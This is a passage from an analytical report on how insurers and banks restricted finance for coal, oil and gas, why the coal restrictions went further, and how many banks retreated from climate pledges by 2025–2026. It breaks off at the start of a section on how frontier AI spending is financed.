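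Carradori and colleagues looked at mines that, at the start of the period, had at least one insurer that would later adopt a policy restricting coal. About a year after the first of those insurers did so, these mines were 2.8 percentage points more likely to have been abandoned, an increase equal to a quarter of the average rate of 11%. The effect was no stronger at mines with poor safety records and, if anything, stronger where coal prices were higher. Both findings are evidence that insurers weren't only leaving mines that had already failed. For mines that lost an insurer and could not replace it, the estimated increase in the chance of abandonment was about 12 percentage points.

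The averages include some insurers that did the opposite of what their policies would suggest. Among the companies that adopted a coal policy, Zurich became one of the main insurers of American coal mines, although it scored 7.4 out of 10 on coal in the 2024 scorecard. Berkshire Hathaway has no coal policy but cut its coverage considerably. According to Public Citizen's *Covering Coal*, the five largest insurers of American coal mining in 2022 together covered at least 41% of the country's output, counting only its 25 largest mines. Four of the five already had coal restrictions. Some policies apply only to new projects, so an insurer can comply and still cover a mine that has been open for decades.

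Without comparable certificates for oil and gas, nobody can say whether insurers' restrictions there have had a similar effect. The available cases are less encouraging for campaigners. Khan describes a report by two campaign groups, based on more than 50 freedom of information requests, which named at least 35 insurers of the terminals that export liquefied natural gas from the American Gulf Coast. The insurers of one terminal, Cameron LNG in Louisiana, included Allianz, AXA, Swiss Re and Zurich, four of the strictest on coal. At another, Rio Grande LNG in Texas, Chubb withdrew after protests by a local tribe, and AIG took its place.

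### Who was asking

The best predictor of an insurer's coal policy, besides its dependence on fossil fuels, is who can put pressure on it. Carradori and colleagues found that insurers listed on a stock exchange were more likely to adopt a coal policy than unlisted insurers, which don't answer publicly to outside shareholders. Insurers with household customers, who might object to their car insurer covering a coal mine, were more likely to adopt one than those that sell only to businesses. Insurers based in countries with stronger climate policies were also more likely to adopt a coal policy, and their coal policies were stricter.

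The same factors predict policies on oil and gas, so they do not explain why coal policies came earlier and went further. They do suggest why the two sectors' policies cluster in the same places. Of the twelve European companies on the 2024 scorecard, all but Lloyd's refuse to insure new oil and gas fields. Khan judged that the large American insurers AIG, Travelers and Liberty Mutual made no meaningful progress that year, and they continued to insure fossil fuel expansion.

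## How did coal's geography help the campaign, and where did it stop it?

Most of the banks and insurers with strict coal policies are in Europe, and few are near a coal mine. Allianz, one of the strictest insurers on coal, is based in Munich, hundreds of kilometres from Germany's big open-pit mines in Lusatia and the Rhineland. Because coal jobs and taxes are concentrated in a few regions, it seems that banks and insurers in the financial centres could give up coal without much local protest, but people in the coal regions had strong reasons to defend it.

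### Why few people near the banks objected

Suppose a country of 50 states has 50,000 coal miners. If each state had 1,000, few politicians would take risks for coal. But if one small state with 700,000 workers had 15,000 of the miners, about one worker in 47 would mine coal, and many others would depend on what miners spend or on schools that coal taxes pay for. A politician who opposed coal there would probably lose elections. A bank chairman in a distant city could oppose it without ever meeting anyone whose job was at stake.

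The figures for the United States are similar. In 2016, fewer than one American worker in 2,500 still mined coal, and many of these miners lived in a few states such as West Virginia, Kentucky and Wyoming.

Some early decisions to sell coal shares were made far from these states. *What Drives Norm Success* (Blondeel, Colgan and Van de Graaf, 2019) reports that Stanford University in California agreed to sell its coal holdings in 2014 but refused two years later to sell the rest of its fossil fuel investments. Hurricane Sandy drew attention to the climate in New York City in 2012, and campaigners asked the city's pension funds to sell their coal shares first. The funds held less coal than oil and gas, and coal's prospects were bad. Mayor Bill de Blasio backed the idea in 2015, and in 2018 the city announced plans to sell its shares in owners of fossil fuel reserves more generally.

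Blondeel and colleagues use cases like this to argue that a campaign spreads when it also solves a problem its targets already have. New York's funds were worried about losing money on coal, so both the climate and financial arguments favoured selling. The researchers do not claim that coal campaigns spread further than others. They expected bans on new coal mines to catch on later than selling shares, because bans fit less well with governments' preference for market solutions. Geography may be another reason, because a pension fund can sell coal shares without putting its neighbours out of work, while a government that bans new mines may lose the votes of people who hoped to work in them.

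### Which governments promised to leave coal

The evidence on local costs is better for governments than for banks. In *Prospects for powering past coal* (2019), Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues studied the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to close their coal power stations and build no new ones unless they capture the carbon. The 30 national and 22 regional governments that were then members had only 4.4% of the world's coal power capacity, and 24 of them had no coal plants. The researchers estimated that the pledges would prevent about 1.6 gigatons of carbon dioxide emissions, while the world's existing coal plants would emit about 150 times as much over their lifetimes.

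The study compared 69 countries that got at least 1% of their electricity from coal, 14 of them members. Members mined less coal per person, imported more of what they burned and had older plants. In a statistical test of 11 characteristics, the best simple prediction of membership combined a small share of coal in the country's electricity with a high score for honest and transparent government from Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' political freedom. Countries that mined a lot of coal were less likely to join, which fits the argument about local resistance. But countries that mine a lot of coal also tend to burn a lot of it, so the test cannot cleanly separate the two effects.

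Countries with dirtier air, which had the most to gain from closing coal plants, were no more likely to join. Jewell and colleagues conclude that governments promised to phase out coal when doing so was cheap and they could afford it.

Germany faced high costs in leaving coal. It got 46% of its electricity from coal, more than any member of the alliance, and mined about half of that coal itself. When a government commission proposed ending coal power by 2038, it also recommended €40 billion of aid for the affected regions, plus compensation for companies, workers and electricity users. A government can pay a coal region to accept the end of coal, but a bank that turns down a loan has nothing similar to offer, so it can expect support mainly from places where nobody needs compensating.

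The study describes the alliance as it was in 2018, and Vinichenko et al (2023) call it a snapshot. South Korea is a later case that does not fit it well. The 2019 model gave only five of the largest coal users more than a 5% chance of joining, and South Korea was not one of them, but it joined at the 2025 climate summit and promised to close most of its 61 coal plants by 2040.

### Where the lending rose and fell

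Bank lending follows a similar geographic pattern, with some large exceptions. The table gives yearly loans and underwriting for thermal coal companies by the bank's home country, from Urgewald's *A growing rift in the finance industry* (2026).

| Banks based in | 2022 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 69 | 75 | +8% |
| United States | 13.6 | 16.7 | +23% |
| Japan | 8.7 | 6.8 | about −20% |
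| European Union | 4.8 | 2.6 | −46% |
| India | 3.5 | 2.8 | −19% |
| Indonesia | 1.4 | 2.3 | +64% |
| South Korea | 0.83 | 1.75 | +111% |
| Taiwan | 0.87 | 0.41 | −53% |
| Thailand | 0.81 | 0.21 | −74% |
| Malaysia | 0.75 | 0.09 | −88% |

Banks in six of the ten places cut coal finance by a total of about $6.5 billion a year, but banks in the other four added about $11 billion, so the world total hardly moved.

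Chinese banks supplied 62% of the money over the four years, but 99% of their coal finance goes to Chinese companies, so very little of their increase can have replaced European loans elsewhere. Excluding China, world coal finance fell from about $45 billion in 2022 to about $43 billion in 2025. Outside the two largest lending countries, China and the United States, it fell by roughly 16%, from about $31 billion to about $26 billion, which was much less than the fall in the European Union.

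Only part of the decline came from exclusion policies. In Malaysia, four of the largest banks adopted coal restrictions between 2020 and 2022, and the fall that followed was the steepest in the table. But many Thai banks without a policy also cut their coal finance sharply. Only two of India's 30 largest banks have an explicit exclusion or phase-out policy, and Urgewald suggests that lending there fell because solar and wind were growing faster than coal. India added 88 gigawatts of solar and wind in two years but only 14 gigawatts of coal, according to the Canadian Mining Journal.

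Britain is the clearest sign that a bank's distance from coal mining is not enough to end its coal finance, because its clients may still depend on coal. The British government helped to launch the alliance and had promised to end coal power by 2025, so a London bank had little reason to fear local anger if it restricted coal finance. Yet British banks' coal finance rose by 17% between 2022 and 2025, mostly because of Barclays and, to a lesser extent, HSBC. Some of Barclays' coal clients are in the United States, where Sierra Club (2023), an American environmental group, ranked it with five American banks as the six largest financiers of companies that own coal plants.

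Coal finance rose in both Indonesia and South Korea, which fit the argument about local defenders in different ways. Indonesia mines a great deal of coal and plans to burn more at home. Urgewald thinks Indonesian banks were partly filling the gap left by foreign banks that no longer fund new coal projects. Only two Indonesian banks have adopted coal restrictions, and they are the only two whose coal finance fell significantly. South Korea imports nearly all its coal, so it has few miners to protect. Most of the growth in its coal finance seems to come from KEPCO, the national power company, which still relies heavily on coal and gas. A large state-owned borrower can evidently keep its country's banks financing coal even after the government has promised to phase it out.

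China gave up coal abroad much more readily than at home. It was the largest funder of coal plants in other countries when President Xi Jinping promised in 2021 to stop. China has since cancelled most of the overseas plants it was planning then, according to the Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says China kept promise to stop funding overseas coal plants*, although experts say some Chinese companies use loopholes to keep investing. At home, only one Chinese financial institution restricts finance for coal. Chinese companies account for 70% of the coal power capacity planned worldwide, and Indian companies for another 18%, according to Urgewald's *The Global Coal Exit List 2026* (2026). Most new plants will therefore be built in two countries whose banks have hardly any policies against financing them.

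### How far a European refusal reaches

European banks can hurt only the companies that borrow from them. IMF economists Schwerhoff and Sy added up the coal finance that flowed between world regions from 2016 to 2020. The table uses their totals to show what share of each region's coal finance came from banks in each part of the world.

| Where the coal company is | From Asia-Pacific banks | From European banks | From banks in the Americas | From banks elsewhere |
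|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 87% | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| Europe | 16% | 68% | 14% | 2% |
| The Americas | 13% | 22% | 64% | under 1% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 41% | 20% | 13% | 26% |

These figures use a different count from the newer Urgewald totals, so they are more reliable for who lent to whom than for how much. European banks supplied more than a fifth of the finance for coal companies in the Americas but only about 6% in Asia and the Pacific. If every European bank had refused coal, a mining company in Kentucky would have had more trouble raising money than one in China or Indonesia.

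The figures help explain how Green and Vallee could find large effects on the clients of strict banks while world coal use kept growing, since few of those clients were in Asia. European banks that still had coal loans at the end of 2020 were also heavily exposed to them. The loans averaged 21% of these banks' equity, compared with 8% in Asia-Pacific. Equity absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors or lenders lose anything, so these European banks would have had trouble writing off their coal loans quickly.

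Some banks may have stopped lending to coal between 2018 and 2020 because their clients stopped borrowing, since the number of coal companies taking out loans also fell. The data also end in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when lending to many industries was unusual.

### What a phase-out law does to lending

Schwerhoff and Sy also tested whether a government's promise to leave coal affects how much its companies can borrow. They scored each country from 0, for no commitment to end coal power, to 4, for a commitment written into law. They then measured coal finance between pairs of countries, controlling for income, trade, distance and how developed each country's financial system was.

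Companies in countries with firmer commitments received less coal finance. Each step up the commitment scale was associated with about 24–35% less, depending on the version of the test, and with a little over 50% less among countries that got at least a quarter of their electricity from coal. This suggests that commitments mattered most in countries that relied heavily on coal, where they were hardest to make.

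It is harder to show that the promises caused the difference, since a country that already borrows little for coal can easily promise to leave it. To get around this, the researchers used the death rates of European settlers in colonial times. Places where more settlers survived tended to develop stronger institutions, which make a binding promise easier today. Modern coal lending can't have caused the settlers' deaths, but settler survival may affect lending in other ways, for example by making a country more attractive to foreign banks in general. The resulting estimate is also hard to believe, because it implies that one step up the scale cuts coal finance by about 90%. The link between firm commitments and less coal finance seems real, but its size is very uncertain.

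But companies in countries with earlier deadlines borrowed more for coal than those in countries with later ones. Schwerhoff and Sy suggest that owners may hurry to use their mines and plants before the closing date, an effect economists call the green paradox. Banks in countries with firm phase-outs did not lend less to coal companies abroad, and in some versions of the test they lent slightly more. Schwerhoff and Sy write in their conclusion that countries provide less coal finance after joining the alliance, but their estimates don't support this.

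A phase-out law therefore seems to reduce lending to a country's own coal companies without stopping its banks from lending to coal elsewhere. Sondershaus's results for German banks are similar. The alliance's members promise only to stop burning coal for electricity, so a member doesn't break its promise if its banks lend to mines abroad.

### Coal's defenders in the United States

In the United States, large financial centres and large coal regions share one national government. A senator from a coal state votes on the laws that govern New York's banks, whereas a mining region in Poland has much less power over a bank in Paris. This is probably one reason banks retreated from their coal rules more in the United States than in the European Union.

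Coal states first used their own banking contracts against the campaign. In 2022 West Virginia passed a law that lets its treasurer bar financial companies that boycott fossil fuels from state banking contracts. That July the treasurer, Riley Moore, put BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo on a list of restricted firms. US Bancorp avoided the list by dropping its policies against financing coal.

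The list seems to have had less effect on the New York banks. A state blacklist works best against a bank that does enough business in the state for its loss to matter, and West Virginia's government is a small client for a bank of JPMorgan's size. JPMorgan still had its coal exclusions in the report it published in April 2024, almost two years later. Morgan Stanley, also on the list, still had its coal rules in April 2026.

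The federal government can do much more. It has ordered Michigan's J.H. Campbell plant to keep running, issuing the first order eight days before the plant was due to close. Coal's defenders in this case were mostly in Washington. Michigan has no coal mines, and the plant's owner, Consumers Energy, had planned to shut it. Bloomberg Law's *Cost of Trump's Coal Push Plays Out in Dollars, Noise and Health* (2026) reports neighbours' complaints of clouds of coal dust and machinery so loud that one man's wife sometimes cannot sleep.

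Bank of America and Wells Fargo joined JPMorgan in renewing Consumers Energy's $1.1 billion credit line, according to Valori. Consumers Energy supplies electricity and gas to much of Michigan and would need a credit line with or without the plant, so the renewal doesn't show that the banks were paying for Trump's coal policy. A bank that refused would have punished the company for obeying an order to keep open a plant it wanted to close. Even a strict policy covering whole companies would have been awkward to apply, since such policies usually judge a company by its coal business and its plan to leave coal, and the government had blocked the plan.

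In August 2025 President Trump also put direct federal pressure on banks, signing an executive order that told regulators to act against any bank that refuses customers because of their politics or because their lawful business is out of favour. Supporters say a bank should judge a legal business by its finances and treat a coal miner who repays loans the same as other borrowers. Banks usually answer that coal's prospects are a financial risk like any other. That answer is weaker when coal use is rising, as it was in the United States in 2025.

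### Banks that dropped their rules and banks that kept them

JPMorgan replaced its coal exclusions in October 2025, two months after the order. ShareAction, a British group that presses investors to vote on climate issues, advised shareholders to vote against re-electing JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, because of the change. ShareAction's *Director Voting Research Note JPMorgan Chase* (2026) compares the bank's old and new rules with those of two rivals.

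| Thermal coal financing | JPMorgan until October 2025 | JPMorgan since then | Citi | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project finance for a new mine | Banned | Case by case | Banned, with exceptions | Banned |
| Project finance for a new power plant | Banned, with exceptions | Case by case | Banned | Banned, with exceptions |
| General finance for mining companies | None if most revenue comes from coal mining | Case by case | No help selling bonds or shares, and no merger advice, at 25% of revenue or more | None above 20% of revenue, unless the company is diversifying |
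| General finance for power companies | No limit | No limit | No new clients with 20% or more of their power from coal, unless they have a low-carbon plan | No limit |

All the limits on general finance have significant exceptions, so none of the banks is as strict as the table suggests. Still, Citi and Morgan Stanley faced the same government as JPMorgan and kept their rules, at least until April 2026. The order may have influenced JPMorgan, but it didn't oblige it to change its policy. Goldman Sachs made the same change as JPMorgan, and Niko Lusiani of the Rainforest Action Network says Bank of America has abandoned its coal restrictions too.

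Blondeel and colleagues' arguments about how campaigns spread could apply in reverse here. Investors who left coal because it looked like a bad investment had less reason to stay away once American power companies were burning more of it. Coal's supporters could also tie their cause to the problem banks and governments already had of keeping enough power plants open to meet growing demand. Banks that had justified their coal rules mainly by financial risk may have found them harder to defend than banks that had cited the climate, though nobody seems to have tested this.

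It is also unclear how much the rule change will affect lending. JPMorgan's coal finance rose by 45% between 2022 and 2025, to $2.2 billion, and some of the increase came while the exclusions were still in force. In Urgewald's previous count, which ShareAction cites, it grew from $1.5 billion in 2022 to $1.7 billion in 2024. The old rules never limited general loans to power companies.

JPMorgan could in principle turn down as many coal deals through case-by-case review as it did under its old rules. But outsiders can no longer check a new mine loan against a published ban, because the bank reviews deals in private.

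## Why did restrictions on oil and gas stay weak?

JPMorgan's October 2025 policy rewrite covered oil and gas as well as coal. According to ShareAction, the bank no longer excludes project finance for Arctic oil and gas and now judges each deal separately. The Arctic exclusion had been the main oil and gas restriction at several large North American banks, and they had never lost much business because of it.

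### What banks agreed to refuse

Banks first restricted funding for Arctic drilling and tar sands, which cost more to develop than most other oil and already had determined opponents. Tar sands are deposits of sand and heavy oil, found mostly in Canada, that take a lot of energy to turn into fuel. When the US government first auctioned drilling rights in Alaska's Arctic wildlife refuge, in January 2021, no major oil company bid. A bank that promised not to fund drilling there gave up little business, much like one that refused loans for mountaintop removal while that kind of mining was disappearing. Refusing tar sands companies meant losing real clients, but those companies could still borrow from Canada's own large banks.

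Between 2021 and 2023 some European banks went further and stopped providing project finance for new oil and gas fields. HSBC said in December 2022 that it would no longer fund new fields directly, but it kept lending to the companies that develop them.

A ban on project finance does little by itself. BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, says it stopped financing oil projects in 2016. Five years later it still supplied $20.5 billion to fossil fuel companies, according to Banking on Climate Chaos, more than any other EU bank in the report's sample.

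Recent changes have mostly loosened the rules. At least 12 of the 65 largest banks changed their oil and gas policies in the year to May 2026, and eight of the 12 removed or weakened something. Four of the eight were North American, and the others were HSBC, NatWest, Santander and Nordea. HSBC kept its commitments but added a foreword to its climate plan that allows exceptions "within the intention of the policy".

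### How oil and gas companies pay for new fields

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that state-owned companies produce more than half of the world's oil and gas, and that the seven largest Western companies produce less than 13%. A state-owned company can pay for drilling from its sales, and its government can support it if it runs short. Saudi Aramco, the largest oil producer, received $17.8 billion from banks in 2021, only $0.5 billion in 2023 and $16.9 billion in 2024. Refusing to lend puts little pressure on a company that can almost stop borrowing for a year.

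The Western majors are nearly as hard to hurt by refusing them loans. In 2024 ExxonMobil took in about $55 billion in cash from its operations, invested about $28 billion, and paid its shareholders about $36 billion. It covered the difference by selling assets and drawing on its savings. More than half of the payout went to share buybacks, which a company can stop at any time. If every bank had refused to lend to ExxonMobil that year, it could have cut its buybacks and kept its drilling plans.

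The table reflects this. It lists the ten fossil fuel companies that received the most bank finance between 2021 and 2025, as counted by Banking on Climate Chaos across about 2,000 banks.

| Company | Main business | 2021–2025 ($ billion) | 2025 alone ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enbridge | North American pipelines | 122.7 | 24.0 |
| Vitol | Oil trading | 91.0 | 15.4 |
| Venture Global | US gas exports by sea | 80.2 | 32.9 |
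| Energy Transfer | US pipelines | 80.1 | 20.3 |
| TC Energy | North American pipelines | 66.6 | 6.9 |
| Trafigura | Commodity trading | 58.9 | 10.6 |
| Saudi Aramco | State-owned oil production | 57.4 | 9.2 |
| Sinochem | State-owned Chinese chemicals and oil | 56.1 | 16.5 |
| State Power Investment Corporation | State-owned Chinese electricity | 54.8 | 10.1 |
| Duke Energy | US electricity and gas | 50.5 | 10.6 |

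Aramco is the only company here that mainly produces oil or gas, and none of the Western majors appears. Most of the others move, trade or burn the fuel. Pipelines and export terminals cost billions before they earn anything, so their owners borrow heavily, and traders need credit to buy cargoes they have not yet sold. Banks could therefore put more pressure on the companies that carry oil and gas than on the largest producers, but the policies mostly target fields and seldom restrict companies building new liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminals.

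These borrowers are also very large clients. Venture Global's $32.9 billion in bank financing in 2025 is about three-quarters of the total Urgewald counts from banks outside China to all thermal coal companies, though the two reports count differently. Banks also committed $52 billion in 2025 to help fossil fuel companies buy each other or their assets. A bank that turned away a company of this size would probably give up much more in fees than it did by refusing a coal miner.

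### The producers that do need banks

Smaller independent producers, which have no large refineries or worldwide business to support them, are more like coal mining companies. Many borrow against the oil and gas they have yet to extract. The bank estimates what those reserves will earn, lends up to a fraction of that value, and recalculates the limit about every six months.

Suppose a producer's reserves are worth $500 million and its bank lends up to 60% of that, or $300 million. The producer has borrowed $270 million when the oil price falls and the value of its reserves drops to $400 million. The new limit is $240 million, so it must repay $30 million just as its income shrinks. If its bank also stops financing oil and gas at that point, the producer has to find another lender for the remaining $240 million.

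Ryan Dunfield runs SAF Group, one of the larger private lenders to Canada's energy companies. He said in 2024 that European banks had backed out of Canadian oil and gas over the previous five years, and he thought this was hardest on mid-sized companies with few other lines of business. SAF started a C$750 million fund for energy companies and now has about C$2 billion in the sector. It lends C$20–250 million at a time, for two to five years.

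Private credit for oil and gas has grown fast but is still a small source of money. The data company Preqin counted over $9 billion of deals in 2022 and 2023, up from $450 million in the two years before. This excludes undisclosed deals, so the true figure is higher. But the 65 largest banks committed $727 billion to fossil fuels in 2023 alone. Private lenders therefore replaced a little of the funding that some companies lost, and most companies had lost none.

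Replacement financing also costs more. Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, borrowed $1.1 billion from 17 private lenders and one bank at 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, which adds about $72 million a year to the benchmark interest. A bank loan at 3 points above the benchmark would add $33 million. An oil producer without a bank may get better terms than a coal miner, but even half of that difference could make a small field not worth drilling.

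### Few customers could switch

A power company could replace coal with gas or wind, and its customers would not notice. Oil is harder to replace because so many people own machines that burn it. It supplies about nine-tenths of the energy used in transport, mostly in vehicles that last well over a decade. Aircraft and ships have few affordable alternatives, and chemical plants make plastics and fertiliser from oil and gas. Electric cars are the main exception. They made up more than a fifth of new car sales worldwide in 2024, but most cars on the road will burn petrol or diesel for years. A bank that refused to finance oil therefore could not easily name a substitute for the people who use it.

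Gas also benefited from coal's decline. A gas power station emits about half as much carbon dioxide as a coal one for the same electricity, so a bank could refuse a coal plant, lend for the gas plant that replaced it, and count both decisions as climate policy. Campaigners object that gas leaks on its way to the power station. Unburned gas is mostly methane, which warms the planet far more than carbon dioxide over a few decades, so leaks of a few percent can cancel the advantage over coal. The objection is sound, but leakage depends on how well companies run their wells and pipelines, so it is a poor reason to refuse gas altogether.

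Long contracts make gas attractive to lenders too. A company that builds an LNG export terminal usually sells most of the gas in advance for 15 to 20 years, so its banks know who will pay and for how long. A coal power station in a market full of cheap gas had no such guarantee. Some lenders look even further ahead. Standard Chartered led a $1.7 billion loan to the oil and gas company Remal Energy that falls due in May 2053, three years after most banks' net-zero target date.

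Demand for electricity from data centres has given banks another reason to finance gas. In 2025 Santander helped the investment firm Blackstone buy a 620-megawatt gas plant in Pennsylvania, which Blackstone described as well placed to power AI. Finance for companies planning new power stations, which in the oil and gas sector mostly burn gas, rose from $154 billion in 2024 to $199 billion in 2025, according to Rainforest Action Network's *Global banks financed fossil fuels with $8.7 trillion since the Paris Agreement* (2026). The data do not separate plants for AI from the others.

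### Two energy crises

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments that had mostly worried about gas as a source of emissions needed to buy it from countries other than Russia, and several rushed to build import terminals. A bank that refused to finance gas could now be in conflict with its own government.

Despite the crisis, fossil fuel finance from the 65 largest banks fell in 2022 and 2023, then climbed back to its 2021 level by 2025. Banking on Climate Chaos attributes the rise partly to the weakening of climate policies over the same period. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that high prices in 2022 gave oil and gas companies enough cash to borrow less, and they borrowed again when prices came down. Lending by banks that never had a strict policy followed the same pattern, so policy changes cannot explain all of it.

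The war in the Middle East in 2026 was a larger shock. Closing the Strait of Hormuz cut off about a fifth of the world's LNG supply and roughly doubled wholesale gas prices in the EU. The war came after the lending surge of 2025, so it cannot explain it, but it strengthened the banks' defence of that lending. Asked about the new figures, JPMorgan said it supports all kinds of energy "with a focus on reliability, affordability, security and long-term resilience", and Citi cited a real need for secure and affordable energy today, according to Truthdig's *Fossil Fuel Financing Surges as Big Banks Retreat From Climate Pledges* (2026).

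Campaigners draw the opposite lesson. Richard Brooks of Stand.earth told the climate news site DeSmog that the war had "trashed" LNG's reputation for reliability, and that customers in Asia and Europe were giving up gas for good. Niko Lusiani of the Rainforest Action Network argued that new terminals tie importing countries to a fuel with a volatile price while solar power and batteries are spreading quickly in those markets.

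The banks are right about the short term and the campaigners about the long term. A country that loses its gas supply this month cannot build enough solar farms by next month, so it buys gas elsewhere or burns coal, as Japan and Korea did. But a new export terminal also takes years to build, so it cannot help in the crisis that banks use to justify it. By the time it opens, its customers may have found alternatives. Long contracts pass some of this risk from lenders to buyers, which may be why banks worry about it less than campaigners do.

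### What pressure achieved

The broadest evidence that pressure affected oil and gas comes from the years before most banks had policies. Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues (2021), in *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?*, studied new loans, bonds and shares in 33 countries from 2000 to 2015. Domestic oil and gas companies raised less new money in countries where more investors pledged to sell their oil and gas holdings. The link was stronger where environmental policy was stricter.

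This link does not show that the pledges caused the fall. Countries whose pension funds make such pledges may also have governments that discourage drilling, and lenders could be responding to those governments. Cojoianu and colleagues also found that banks in countries with many pledges and strict environmental policies provided more finance to oil and gas companies abroad, so some of the money that domestic companies lost probably went to foreign ones. Ascui told the University of Edinburgh Business School (2021) that the movement was having an effect, but that oil and gas finance worldwide had still grown by over 8% a year since 2008.

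*Economics and Climate Justice Activism*, a working paper from the University of Massachusetts, found that divestment campaigns had done no significant economic damage to fossil fuel companies. This is compatible with Cojoianu and colleagues' result, because the working paper covers share prices and the value of holdings that investors sold, while Cojoianu and colleagues study new financing. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula suggests that other investors can take over existing shares with little effect on the price.

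The clearest recent effect is at French banks. In 2023 BNP Paribas ruled out finance dedicated to new oil and gas fields, and it now plans to cut its finance for oil exploration and production by 80% by 2030. Its finance for companies expanding fossil fuels fell from $10.4 billion in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2023 and was $3.5 billion in 2025. Expansion finance across the whole sample fell by 14% in 2023 and then rose well above its 2022 level, so a general decline doesn't explain the drop at BNP Paribas. Lucie Pinson, the founder of Reclaim Finance, credits public pressure for the cuts at BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole.

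Other EU banks made up for most of the French cuts. The table compares the seven EU banks with the most fossil fuel finance in 2025.

| Bank | Country | 2021 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | France | 20.5 | 10.0 | −51% |
| Société Générale | France | 18.5 | 11.3 | −39% |
| Crédit Agricole | France | 15.9 | 11.0 | −31% |
| ING | Netherlands | 12.3 | 12.0 | −2% |
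| Deutsche Bank | Germany | 11.1 | 17.7 | +59% |
| Santander | Spain | 8.7 | 16.8 | +93% |
| BBVA | Spain | 5.9 | 10.8 | +83% |
| All seven | | 92.9 | 89.6 | −4% |

The French banks cut $22.6 billion, and Deutsche Bank, Santander and BBVA added $19.6 billion. The totals do not show whether the two groups lent to the same companies, and the Spanish banks may only have expanded in the Americas. But large borrowers seem to have had no trouble raising money. In 2025, TotalEnergies, the largest French oil company, raised $16.9 billion from banks, 86% more than the year before, even though BNP Paribas cut its fossil fuel finance by 28% that year.

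Banks outside Europe also joined deals that a strict European policy would forbid. Chinese banks do most of their business at home, but in 2025 they helped to fund large project loans for the American LNG developers Cheniere, Venture Global, NextDecade and Sempra. Japanese banks sent over half of their fossil fuel finance to companies based in the United States. EU banks provide only about 11% of the world's bank finance for fossil fuels, and Rickman and colleagues estimate, using a model, that other banks would replace more than 80% of it. By that estimate, the industry would lose about 2% of its bank finance if every EU bank refused all fossil fuel companies. The majors and state-owned producers hardly depend on bank finance.

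### The end of the banks' alliance

Other lenders can more easily replace banks that leave one at a time, so an agreement among many banks could have mattered more than any single bank's policy. The closest they came was the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members promised to align their lending, investment and underwriting with net-zero emissions by 2050. They had to set emissions targets, but the alliance did not require them to refuse any client.

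Members began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The departures started in the United States and spread to Canada and beyond (ESG Dive, 2025). HSBC and Barclays also left. According to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025), some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing not to deal with a customer. In August 2025 the alliance proposed to end membership and only publish guidance. The remaining banks voted for this, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

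The antitrust allegation matters more for oil and gas than for coal. Banks with coal policies had supplied 60% of the coal industry's debt, so their separate decisions were enough to hurt some miners. In oil and gas, too few banks refuse financing for separate decisions to have that effect, so they would need to act together, which the lawmakers said was illegal. The allegation can work even if it fails in court, because a bank can avoid the risk by leaving.

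The alliance's closure removed few limits on lending. Its members had set targets for financed emissions, the share of a borrower's emissions that a bank attributes to its own loans. A bank can meet such a target without lending less if its clients become cleaner or it takes on cleaner ones. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) set targets for oil and gas, power and cars in 2022. Its fossil fuel finance was $36.5 billion in 2021 and $36.6 billion in 2025.

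### Why banks say they retreated

RBC dropped those 2030 targets in April 2026 but kept its 2050 ambition, while its rival Scotiabank dropped both its 2030 targets and its goal of net-zero financed emissions by 2050. The Canadian Press' *RBC, Scotiabank pull back on climate goals* (2026) reports their reasons. RBC said the targets were "not reasonably achievable" given government policy, geopolitics and demand for energy. Scotiabank cited American cuts to clean energy support, the end of Canada's consumer carbon tax, the lack of a Canadian cap on oil and gas emissions, and slow progress on carbon capture. It also cited AI's growing demand for energy.

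These reasons are partly fair. A bank's financed emissions depend on what its clients do, and a Canadian oil producer has less reason to cut emissions if no law requires it. But the same reasoning undermines the original targets, because the banks set them without knowing whether governments would act. It also doesn't explain why RBC dropped its Arctic restriction, since a bank can refuse Arctic projects whatever the government does.

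Santander weakened its targets instead of dropping them. It used to aim for lower total emissions from its oil and gas clients and now aims for lower emissions per unit of energy. If clients cut emissions per barrel by 10% and produce 20% more barrels, the bank meets a 10% reduction target while total emissions rise by 8%. Santander also stopped counting the emissions from burning the oil and gas that its clients sell, which are by far the largest part of those clients' emissions.

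The TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), from a research group at the London School of Economics, assessed 36 large banks on 72 indicators and found that their climate ambition had declined overall in the past three years. Banks set the most sector targets in 2022 and 2023, and none of the banks it assessed throughout the past three years set a new 2030 target in 2026. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the alliance had given its members deadlines for setting targets and few banks would adopt a new 2030 goal with four years left. But that does not explain why some banks cancelled existing targets. European banks scored best, partly because EU law requires them to disclose more about the emissions they finance, while most of the lowest scores went to Chinese and American banks, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

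Campaigners disagree about what to do next. Pinson wants to keep up the pressure on banks, since BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole cut their finance without being legally required to. Diogo Silva of BankTrack says voluntary pledges have had long enough to work and wants binding rules. The French figures support Pinson's claim that a policy can change what one bank does, but the rest of the table supports Silva's doubts about what this achieves. An EU law could stop Deutsche Bank and Santander from increasing their finance while the French banks cut theirs, though it would not bind the American, Japanese and Chinese banks that supply more than half of the money.

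## Who pays for frontier AI, and who could refuse to?

Banks' rules had little effect on the largest oil companies, which can pay for drilling from their own earnings. The technology companies that spend the most on AI could mostly fund their spending this way until about 2024, but they now borrow heavily. The independent developers that rent computing power from them have begun to raise money on the stock market. The table shows how much each kind of spender depended on outside finance in late 2026.

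| Who spends | Share paid with outside money | Who supplies the money |
|---|---|---|
| The five largest cloud companies | At least a third of 2026 investment | Bond investors all over the world |
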